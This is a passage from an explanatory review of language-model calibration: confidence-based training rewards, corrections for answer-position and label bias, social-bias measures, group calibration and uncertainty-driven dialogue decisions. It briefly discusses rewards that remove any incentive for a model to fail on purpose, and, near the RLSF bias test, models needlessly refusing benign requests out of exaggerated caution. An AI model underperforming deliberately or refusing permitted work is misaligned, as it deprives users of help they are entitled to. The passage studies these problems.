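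Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards never give a model a reason to fail on purpose. They build on the scoring rule with confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Averaging that rule over many targets gives such a reward. The RLCR reward is one of these averages, with more weight on low targets than on high ones.

Different weights make models lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the experiments mostly matched the theory. Rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfident models. The reward at the opposite end, which weights all targets equally, gave good calibration on one set of mathematics problems. But on the easy DeepMath problems, models trained with it were only 33.1% accurate, compared with 53.1% for models rewarded only for right answers. A reward that is safe in theory can therefore still make the task harder to learn.

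### Learning from the model's own confidence

All these rewards require knowing the right answer during training, which is practical for trivia and mathematics but much less so for travel advice. Van Niekerk, Gašić and their colleagues at Düsseldorf developed reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF), which instead uses the model's own confidence as the training signal, so the training questions don't need known answers.

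RLSF first has the model write ten replies to each question. Each reply starts with a different one of the model's ten most probable first tokens and continues with the most probable token at every step. One reply may begin with a number and answer immediately, while another may begin with "Let's" and work through the problem. RLSF builds on earlier research that found that replies with step-by-step reasoning tend to end in more confident answers.

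Van Niekerk and colleagues then locate the final answer in each reply and measure how clearly the model preferred its tokens over the alternatives:

confidence = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (probability of the top token − probability of the second token)

The sum runs over the M tokens of the answer. Suppose the answer is "27", written as two tokens. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and the next best token 0.05, the gap is 0.85. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.4 and the next best token 0.35, the gap is 0.05. The confidence is the average of the two gaps, 0.45. The gap is more informative than the top probability alone, since a token with a probability of 0.6 is a much safer choice when the next best has 0.1 than when it has 0.35.

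RLSF ranks the ten replies by this score and pairs more confident replies with less confident ones. It treats the more confident reply in each pair as the better one, whereas ordinary post-training would use a person's preference. The researchers tried two ways of learning from the pairs.

In the version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a separate reward model first learns to score the preferred reply in each pair higher than the other. The language model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. PPO limits how much each update changes the language model.

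The version with direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. It uses no reward model and no new replies.

Generating ten replies and keeping the most confident answer also works without any training, but it takes ten times as much computation for every question. RLSF generates the extra replies only during training, so the finished model writes one reply per question.

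### Mixed results for self-feedback

The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of arithmetic problems. The Qwen model had already been trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy, PPO | ECE before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO | ECE, best of ten replies without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
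| Gemma 2 (2B), ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 16.1% | 5.1% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 19.6% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 42.9% | 41.9% | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 20.8% | 18.4% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

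With PPO, ECE fell substantially on both multiple-choice sets. On arithmetic, it fell slightly for Qwen and rose slightly for Gemma 2. DPO made calibration worse in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, where accuracy also fell, to 50.7%.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the two arithmetic models with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences. Their ECE rose on both sets of problems, going from 12.2% to 17.8% for Gemma 2 on GSM8K. RLSF with PPO avoided most of this increase even where it did not improve calibration, but RLSF with DPO raised Gemma 2's ECE on GSM8K almost as much, to 17.4%.

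Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that RLSF helps most when a model starts out poorly calibrated. This conclusion fits the accuracy figures better than the calibration figures. ECE fell most, from 16.1% to 5.1%, for Gemma 2 on ARC Easy, a combination they selected as an example of good calibration.

That result also provides little evidence about overconfidence. Gemma 2 got 97% of the ARC Easy questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 points of its 16.1% calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, and a method that favours confident replies is well suited to correcting that.

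Phi-2 improved for a different reason. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 80% before training and 81% afterwards, and its ECE fell because it got more questions right. Qwen's results on GSM8K support the same explanation. A model that gets 58.6% of its answers right and is always fully confident has an ECE of 41.4%, and Qwen's ECE after RLSF was 41.9%.

Overconfidence did fall in individual cases. Before RLSF, the model chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" with a probability of 0.993. Afterward it still chose "fatigue", but with a probability of 0.712, and the probability of "knowledge" rose from 0.004 to 0.138. The averages suggest that such cases were not typical, or that rising confidence in other cases cancelled them out.

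Confidence contains information about the quality of a reply. When the RLSF reward models picked the better of two solutions to a mathematics problem, they agreed with human judges 76% to 81% of the time, although they were trained on questions alone. Chance would give 50%, and reward models trained on human preferences reach about 97%. RLSF's gains in accuracy most plausibly come from better reasoning, and on CommonsenseQA those gains account for the lower calibration error.

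### How rewarding confidence can entrench errors

RLSF ranks replies without using labels that show which are correct. For example, when a model is asked how much of their brains people use, its replies repeating the 10% myth might end with a gap of 0.9 and its correct replies with a gap of 0.6. RLSF would then rank the myth higher, and training would make the model more likely to repeat it. RLCR would penalise the same reply because its reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

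Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce errors that come from gaps in a model's factual knowledge, and write that it is better suited to refining reasoning than to acquiring knowledge. They also warn that a model rewarded for its own confidence over many rounds could become highly confident in replies that no longer match what people want. They tested a single round on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and suggest repeated rounds as future research.

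In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models answer MMLU questions, write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. Overconfidence generally grew with each round, and one model also became less accurate when it revised its answers without reasoning step by step. This is only indirect evidence about RLSF, because the procedure mostly changes the prompt instead of training the model. It still gives some reason for caution about repeating RLSF, since in both cases the model judges its own work without outside information about when it is wrong.

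To correct the growing overconfidence, Huang and colleagues used the method behind Thermometer, which learns from labelled tasks. This improved calibration, but the paper is inconsistent about when it is best to apply the method. In the abstract, they favour calibrating after every round of revision, but in the introduction they report the lowest error from calibrating once at the end.

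## Whether uncertainty estimates can reveal or reduce bias

Most corrections to confidence do not change which answer a model prefers, so they cannot remove a preference for the wrong one. The sixth premise of the argument for transfer, that bias shows up as uncertainty, is often false when developers look only at the model's confidence in a single answer, because a biased model can be very confident. Developers can detect answer bias, and then remove much of it, by comparing the model's output for a real question with its output for an empty or reordered one. Similar comparisons can reveal social bias, but people first have to decide which differences between answers are unfair.

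### An empty input as a reference

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave it four labelled film reviews and asked whether a new one was positive or negative. Changing the order of the four reviews could move one version's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They traced this instability to three preferences:

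- GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that were common in its training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

A model that leans towards "positive" gives that label a high probability, so its confidence in a single review does not reveal the preference. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. Without a preference, the model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, uses this output to correct the others:

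corrected score of a label = P(label | real input) ÷ P(label | empty input)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" for an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty-input ones gives corrected scores of 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from positive to negative because the review made "positive" less likely than it was for the empty input.

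This works because developers know in advance that an empty input such as "N/A" should favour neither answer. They can therefore find an error in the model's probabilities without the labelled answers they would usually need.

The correction also suits the kind of error that Zhao and colleagues found. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but it still ranked positive reviews above negative ones fairly well. The bias had mainly shifted all the probabilities upwards, so raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made the model 94% accurate. Across their tests, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

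Zhao and colleagues compare the method to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from statistical calibration, which aims to make confidence match accuracy. The corrected 0.61 in the example is therefore a reason to choose "negative", but it does not mean that the answer has a 61% chance of being right.

### When an empty input favours an answer

An input without content can still make a model favour one answer. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts are identical, and the model tends to treat one as following from the other. Dividing by the model's output for this input then penalises a label the model had no general preference for. Accuracy with PaLM 2-S, the smallest version of a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

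Batch calibration instead uses real inputs as the reference. It averages the model's output over a batch of unlabelled questions and divides each prediction by that average. If the model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.7 over many different reviews, the method treats the excess over 0.5 as a preference for that label. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. The table gives the average accuracy on 13 classification tasks, with one example per label in the prompt.

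| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

The method works best when the correct labels are about equally frequent. Suppose 90% of a company's emails are legitimate, and a spam filter correctly gives "legitimate" an average probability of 0.9. If an email has a spam probability of 0.2, dividing by the averages gives corrected scores of 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 for "spam" and 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89 for "legitimate". The filter would block the email because the correction treats a real difference in frequency as bias.

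With PaLM 2-L, batch calibration lowered accuracy on three of the 13 tasks, including both tasks that test whether two texts mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that uses labelled examples to choose how strongly to apply the correction. It raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 74.3% with the label-free version to 75.3%, so most of the benefit required no labels.

### Preferences for certain options

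In a multiple-choice test, a model can prefer a letter or a place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question:

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (30B) | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
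| Llama 2 (70B) | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA scores far higher on the same multiple-choice questions when the right answer is always A. The preferred letter varies between models, so developers can't apply the same correction to all of them.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of the letters from that of the order by shuffling or removing the letters without changing the order of the options. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of right answers that the model found varied across the four letters with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters left this almost unchanged at 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. The model's preference was therefore mainly for particular letters. Some other models also preferred certain positions in the list. Most models became less accurate without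 letters, so removing them is not a good remedy.

Zheng and colleagues propose PriDe, which assumes that the model's output combines two independent parts:

probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

PriDe estimates the preference for each letter by rotating the options, so that each one appears once beside each letter. Suppose a question offers Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. With Canberra as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. With Canberra as option B, it gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities for each letter and taking the square root gives 0.57 for A and 0.35 for B. The cities affect both results equally, so their effect cancels out when the results are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves a preference of 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B.

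PriDe corrects the model's other answers by dividing the option probabilities by this preference. If the model gives A a probability of 0.55 on a new question, the correction lowers it to 0.43 and changes the answer to B. PriDe doesn't need to know the correct answers, and it only has to rotate the options in about 5% of the questions. Zheng and colleagues report that the estimated preference also transfers well between subjects.

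Like contextual calibration, the method does not require the correct answer, because rotating the options should not change which answer the model chooses. It also resembles an ensemble, except that the members are different versions of a question instead of different models. A model that always prefers option A can be very confident on every version, so its preference shows only when its answers to the different versions disagree.

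Judging a model's choice by the probability of its first token can mislead, since assistants often reply in sentences. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions whether the first token reliably indicates the answer a model goes on to write. As its full title suggests, it argues that instruction-tuned models choose more consistently than first-token tests imply. A developer whose users see written replies should test how those replies change when the answer options are reordered.

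### Option preferences in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models. They placed the right answer at each of the four letters in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter. The table gives this gap in percentage points for English MMLU questions, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

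| Model | Answer only | Answer only, five examples | Brief reasoning first | Brief reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking a model to think step by step reduced the gap in most cases, though it had barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 tests. Adding examples to the prompt had mixed effects and made the bias far worse in the smallest Qwen model.

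Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. Their smallest model had by far the most, but the pattern is less clear among the others. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3 (32B), 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4, the largest model whose size they give.

The bias was often greater in languages other than English. With brief reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 (32B) had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. Each non-English test used 1,425 questions, so chance could explain gaps of a point or two but not the largest ones.

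Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as "nearly immune" to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias even without long reasoning. They also tested whether accuracy depends on where the needed document appears in a list of 20. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points in any of the four languages tested.

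Language models also favor certain answer positions when they write multiple-choice questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), LLaMA models often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and nearly all the models put it at D too rarely. Removing the option letters made the models more likely to put the right answer first, whereas removing them had reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias when it answered questions. Shuffling the options after the questions are written removes the pattern without any estimate of uncertainty.

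### Social bias in the training text

Suppose 90% of the sentences about nurses in a model's training text refer to the nurse as "she". Next-token training then pushes the model to give "she" a probability of about 0.9 in a sentence like "The nurse said that … would be late", even though the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender.

An ensemble doesn't reveal the problem, because its models agree when they have all learned this stereotype. The ensemble's predictions would look the same for a harmless choice between two words with these frequencies.

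Calibration doesn't reveal bias, because a biased model's probabilities match the text it was trained on and may also match the world. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites US labour statistics in which women make up 90% of nurses. A probability of 0.9 for "she" would therefore be accurate for a randomly chosen American nurse.

However, the same probability can be unfair when the model writes a story or assesses a particular person. If the model always chooses its most probable word, the nurse in every story will be a woman, although 10% of the nurses in the training text were not. A user would see no sign of doubt. Improving the model's calibration would not change this outcome, because the probability would stay at 0.9.

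### Questions that the text does not answer

The objection is weaker for questions whose right answer is "cannot tell". BBQ, a bias benchmark that Parrish and colleagues published in 2021, contains many of them. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with a phone app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone, but the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that gives "the grandfather" a probability of 0.9 is overconfident about this pair, whatever may be true of older people in general.

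Low uncertainty can therefore be evidence of bias, but again only if people know in advance what the model should output, as with the empty film review. It also matters which answer the model is certain about, since high confidence in "cannot tell" would be correct.

A single confident answer also does not show which kind of bias caused it, because the model may simply prefer the first person named. BBQ therefore includes a second question about who was comfortable using the phone. A model that names the grandfather both times may be favoring his position in the text. Choosing him for "uncomfortable" and the grandson for "comfortable" fits the stereotype. BBQ also includes versions that state the answer, so researchers can check whether a model ignores facts that contradict a stereotype.

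Wang and colleagues built a larger dataset, SynthBias, to test stereotypes about gender and occupation. They had GPT-4o write sentences with two occupations and one pronoun, such as one in which a writer and a developer work on a project before "he" submits it. Crowd workers then judged whether the pronoun could refer to each occupation. The final dataset has 14,132 sentences for which at least three-quarters of the workers accepted both readings, and 17,624 for which they settled on one. These judgements provide a direct check on data uncertainty, because a model should not strongly favour one reading when people accept both.

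These references make uncertainty useful for testing a model before release, but they are harder to apply afterward because a chatbot's users don't mark their questions as unanswerable. If the model fails to detect that a text doesn't settle the answer, its high confidence won't trigger a check.

### Comparing two versions of a sentence

Wang and colleagues also propose UCerF, a fairness measure that uses confidence as well as accuracy. It compares a model's answers to two sentences that differ only in the pronoun. For two occupations, the calculation is:

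certainty = 2 − 2^(entropy of the two probabilities)

score of an answer = certainty if it is right, −certainty if it is wrong

fairness = 1 − ½ × |score with one pronoun − score with the other|

Certainty is 0 when both occupations are equally likely and 1 when the model rules one out. Fairness is 1 when both pronouns get the same score, and 0 when the model is completely sure of the right answer with one pronoun and of the wrong answer with the other. The table shows three of the paper's examples with Falcon-40B-Instruct, a 2023 model. The two percentages are the model's probabilities for the right and wrong occupations.

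| What the sentence describes | Stereotypical pronoun | Other pronoun | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician praises a nurse's quick response | 94.0% and 0.0% | 83.4% and 1.3% | 0.96 |
| A physician compliments a nurse on being thorough | 83.0% and 1.7% | 38.6% and 37.1% | 0.55 |
| A nurse hands medical records to a physician | 60.2% and 13.9% | 28.0% and 39.2% | 0.80 |

In the sentence about being thorough, uncertainty reveals a difference between the pronouns that accuracy misses. The model chose the nurse with both pronouns, but with "his" the physician was almost as likely, so sampling the answer several times would often have given the physician.

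UCerF gives a better score to the sentence about medical records, even though changing the pronoun made the model's answer wrong. The measure scores a low-confidence error close to a low-confidence correct answer. This helps detect a tendency in the model, but a user who sees only the final answer is worse off in the case UCerF rates as fairer. UCerF should therefore supplement a comparison of error rates, not replace it.

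Wang and colleagues tested ten models on SynthBias and on WinoBias, an older set of similar sentences. On WinoBias sentences with a clear answer, Mistral-7B ranked fourth for accuracy and fifth on a standard comparison of error rates, but ninth on UCerF because it was very confident in its biased errors. On the corresponding SynthBias sentences, Pythia-1B was the least accurate model, at 64.5%, but also the fairest, because its low confidence kept the differences between pronouns small. Since a model can score well on fairness without being useful, Wang and colleagues also multiply UCerF by accuracy.

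UCerF has a more serious flaw on ambiguous sentences. Because these sentences have no right answer, the formula counts certainty as positive whichever occupation the model chooses. If a model reads every "he" as the physician and every "she" as the nurse, with a probability of 0.95, both scores are 0.78. The difference is then zero, so the model gets a perfect fairness score of 1 even though it always follows the stereotype.

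The flaw may affect the published rankings. On the ambiguous WinoBias sentences, Mistral-7B was the most certain of the ten models and ranked as the fairest. Wang and colleagues want models to be uncertain on such sentences, and they report this uncertainty separately from fairness. When they combined the two measures for eight of the models, Mistral-7B came last. Asking it to reason step by step raised its fairness score on the ambiguous sentences from 0.75 to 0.99, but also made it almost completely certain about questions that cannot be answered from the text.

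The rankings also depend on how researchers measure uncertainty. Pythia-1B ranked first of eight with one alternative measure and sixth with another. The ten models in the main comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The problem with the formula would affect those models too.

### Disagreement between versions

Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues give the sentence "The physician and the nurse discussed the patient's condition before he made a decision." A model gave a probability of 76.6% that "he" meant the physician and 4.5% that it meant the nurse. When "he" was changed to "she", the probabilities were 10.6% for the physician and 83.8% for the nurse. The dataset counts the physician as the right answer in both cases, although the sentence arguably doesn't establish who made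 the decision.

Each answer looks confident by itself. Treating the two versions of the question as members of an ensemble, and rescaling the probabilities of the two occupations to add up to one, gives a total uncertainty of 1.00 bit. The average uncertainty within each version accounts for 0.41 bits, and disagreement between the versions accounts for the other 0.59. The formula for knowledge uncertainty can therefore reveal the influence of gender, provided the ensemble members are versions of the question and not models trained on the same text.

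Averaging the versions can also reduce the bias, just as rotating the answer options can reduce bias toward particular letters. In this example, the averages are 43.6% for the physician and 44.2% for the nurse, which leaves no clear preference. In the sentence about medical records, where "her" led to a wrong answer, the averages are 44.1% for the physician and 26.6% for the nurse, which restores the right answer. These calculations illustrate the method on two sentences and are not a full test of it.

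The method only works for characteristics that developers can change without changing the right answer. Swapping the name on a job application is a reasonable test because the name should not affect the assessment, but swapping a patient's sex may change the correct medical advice. Signs of dialect or social class can be spread throughout a text, so there may be no single word to change. Developers also have to choose what to compare, whereas a preference for the letter A is unwanted in any test.

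### Calibration for different groups

Even a model that never mentions a stereotype can serve one group worse than another. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in English and 100 in Welsh, always with 80% confidence. It gets 90 right in English and 70 in Welsh. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is underconfident by 10 percentage points in English and overconfident by 10 in Welsh. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it gives all 200 answers the same new confidence.

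Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p, question in group g) = p, for every p and every group g

In practice, a small gap is acceptable. A typical algorithm looks for a group and a level of confidence at which the gap is too large, corrects the confidence there and repeats until no large gaps remain. In the example, it would raise confidence to 90% for English and lower it to 70% for Welsh.

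The groups may overlap, and the choice of groups affects which errors are visible. A model could be overconfident by 10 points for younger women and older men, and underconfident by 10 points for older women and younger men. If these four groups are the same size, the errors cancel out in the averages for women, men, younger people and older people. They show up only if the groups checked also include combinations of age and sex.

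Each group also needs enough marked answers. With 100 answers at 80% confidence, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is about 8 points, which is too wide to detect a small gap reliably. A developer checking ten confidence levels in each of twenty groups would need 20,000 marked answers even for that precision.

Research on language models rarely connects calibration with social groups. Yang and colleagues cover bias and uncertainty in separate chapters of their survey, and their discussion of how the topics intersect doesn't pair the two. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models and reported better confidence estimates in question answering. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The technique can therefore work on language models, but these groups of prompts don't necessarily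 correspond to social groups.

### Equal calibration and equal errors

Calibration within each group still does not make errors equally common across groups. Suppose the chatbot now gives every answer a confidence of either 80% or 20%, is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and shows only answers with 80% confidence.

| | English | Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 80% confidence | 50 (40 right) | 25 (20 right) |
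| Answers at 20% confidence | 50 (10 right) | 75 (15 right) |
| Right answers that the system withholds | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Wrong answers that the system shows | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

The answers that users see are 80% accurate in both languages, but Welsh speakers lose more than twice as large a share of the right answers because the chatbot is less accurate in Welsh overall.

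Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general form of this conflict in 2016. If the correct prediction is "yes" more often in one group than in the other, and the predictions are imperfect, then scores that are calibrated in both groups must differ between the groups in their average for "yes" cases, their average for "no" cases, or both. Here, "yes" means that the chatbot's answer is right, and both averages differ. Right answers have an average confidence of 68% in English and 54% in Welsh, while wrong answers average 32% in English and 25% in Welsh.

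Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that developers can sometimes keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, but doing so discards useful information. In the example, they could replace the confidence of a random 29% of the English answers with 50%, the average accuracy in English. The scores would remain calibrated, and the system would withhold 43% of right answers in both languages. English speakers would lose useful answers without any benefit to Welsh speakers. Improving the chatbot's Welsh would instead address the cause of the disparity.

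Withholding uncertain answers can also widen gaps in accuracy if confidence is less reliable for one group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80 answers, 76 right | 50 answers, 30 right |
| Low confidence | 20 answers, 8 right | 50 answers, 32 right |
| Accuracy on all answers | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy on high-confidence answers | 95% | 60% |

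Withholding the low-confidence answers raises overall accuracy from 73% to 82%, but the gap between the groups grows from 22 to 35 points, and accuracy for group B falls. This can happen when the model relies on a stereotype that makes it confident but is often wrong about that group.

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 on five datasets of images and text. Declining uncertain cases could widen differences between groups, especially where the classifiers relied on misleading associations, and it sometimes lowered accuracy for a group. When they first trained the models to be about equally accurate for all groups, declining improved accuracy for every group. They tested classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots that produce free text. A developer who adds an option to decline should check results separately for each group, because the average can improve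 while one group's results get worse.

### The bias test for RLSF

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model's own confidence (RLSF) makes bias worse. They had GPT-4o compare the trained and original models' replies to prompts from XSTest. It chose the trained models' replies 50.7% of the time after training on arithmetic and 51.8% after training on common-sense questions. They conclude that RLSF does not amplify safety-related biases.

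The test does not support a conclusion about social bias. XSTest measures exaggerated caution, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer program because the word sounds violent. A model could answer all such requests helpfully and still assume that every nurse is a woman. A preference rate close to 50% shows only that the judge liked both sets of replies about equally, which would happen if both models were equally biased.

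When van Niekerk and colleagues trained a model on XSTest itself, GPT-4o preferred its replies 63.2% of the time. They interpret this as greater caution and a possible improvement in safety. But on prompts that test for needless refusals, more caution could be the fault the benchmark is meant to detect. The preference rate does not show whether the model became safer or refused more prompts needlessly.

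RLSF is also worth testing for social bias because it could reinforce a stereotype the model is confident in, just as it could reinforce the brain myth. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that relying on a model's own confidence risks overfitting to its idiosyncratic biases. A more informative experiment would test the model on BBQ and on pairs of sentences with swapped pronouns, before and after RLSF training, and measure whether it becomes more confident in stereotyped answers.

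## Using uncertainty in conversations with language models

The last premise of the argument for transfer is that uncertainty estimates improve a system's behaviour. In small dialogue systems, people completed more tasks when the policy received these estimates. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Some systems recognise unclear requests better when they estimate uncertainty about the request separately, but this has not always led to more completed tasks. Language models' stated confidence is also often too high to act on directly.

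### Language models as belief trackers

The closest test of transfer uses a language model as the belief tracker. In *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024) had models read MultiWOZ conversations and list the slots and values the user had asked for. They tested GPT-4 and two smaller models, including Llama 3 (8B), on 999 conversations. They also fine-tuned the smaller models on labelled conversations.

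They compared several measures of confidence in each slot and its value. One multiplies the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Another is the confidence score the model outputs. A third combines these two with a raw token score, using weights fitted on a separate set of labelled conversations. The table gives results for prompts without examples.

| Model | Every slot right | Kind of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
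|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.1% | Stated | 34.5% | 0.529 |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | Stated | 36.4% | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | Token probabilities | 16.4% | 0.624 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 44.6% | Stated | 31.0% | 0.506 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 44.6% | Token probabilities | 16.4% | 0.722 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 44.6% | Combination | 1.8% | 0.725 |

The combination removed most of the fine-tuned model's calibration error but hardly improved how well its confidence separated right values from wrong ones. Three examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 40.8%, but its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right values from wrong ones (AUROC at most 0.542), even when the researchers asked it to check its own predictions.

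Fine-tuning made Llama 3's stated confidence worse at finding errors, probably because of the confidence values it was trained to state. Sun and colleagues had a language model rate how difficult each turn was, then converted "easy" into a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 and "hard" into 0.7 to 0.8. These values did not depend on whether Llama 3 would get the turn right, so it could not learn from them when to lower its confidence.

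The older techniques therefore carried over, but they still relied on a fixed list of slots and on labelled conversations for both training and calibration. Llama 3 also got fewer turns right than the much smaller SetSUMBT, which reached 51% in 2021, although the comparison is rough because MultiWOZ exists in several versions. Sun and colleagues did not connect the confidence scores to a policy, leaving that for future work, so their study does not show whether the scores would make conversations more successful.

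### Turning an estimate into an action

An uncertain system can answer anyway, ask the user, look something up or abstain. The best choice depends on what each action costs as well as on the chance of error. Suppose a wrong booking costs 4 units, a question costs 1, and the user's reply always settles the matter. If p is the chance of error, then:

expected cost of acting = 4 × p

expected cost of asking = 1

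The system should ask whenever p is above 25%.

An overconfident estimate can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of error but reports 90% confidence. It calculates an expected loss of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and makes the booking, although the real expected loss is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Over 100 such requests, its total loss would be about 160 instead of 100.

If every request that a system answers with 90% confidence has a 40% chance of error, developers can correct the estimate or change the threshold. These fixes don't work if the system also reports 90% confidence on requests that it nearly always gets right, because no threshold can separate the two groups. The system then needs better discrimination, meaning that it gives lower confidence to requests it is more likely to get wrong, as well as better calibration.

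A question may also fail to prevent the error. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) gives an approximation for a similar decision, whether to have an agent's next step checked:

gain from checking ≈ chance of error × chance that the check corrects it × improvement from the correction

In the booking example, a question that prevents only half the errors is worth asking when 4 × p × 0.5 is more than 1, so the threshold for p rises from 25% to 50%.

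The chance that a question or a search will prevent an error depends on the error's cause. The table compares two requests, each with a 40% chance of error. In the first, the user's wording is ambiguous, so asking the user a question would prevent 90% of errors and a search only 10%. In the second, the system lacks a fact, so a search would prevent 80% of errors and a question only 10%. The penalty is 0.5 for a search and 2 for abstaining.

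| Action | Expected cost, ambiguous request | Expected cost, missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Ask | 1.16 | 2.44 |
| Look up | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| Abstain | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The system should ask a question in the first case and search in the second, although its confidence would be 60% in both. Abstaining is best only if the chance of error is above 50% and neither asking nor searching would help enough.

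### Deciding when a question is worth asking

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to measure the uncertainty that a clarifying question could resolve. A language model writes such a question and then ten replies a user might give. The semantic entropy of these replies measures how unclear the request is.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model generated a clarifying question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Its simulated answers were "won" 80% of the time and "nominated" 20%, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. A request with only one likely reading would have an entropy close to zero, so the system would answer it without a clarifying question.

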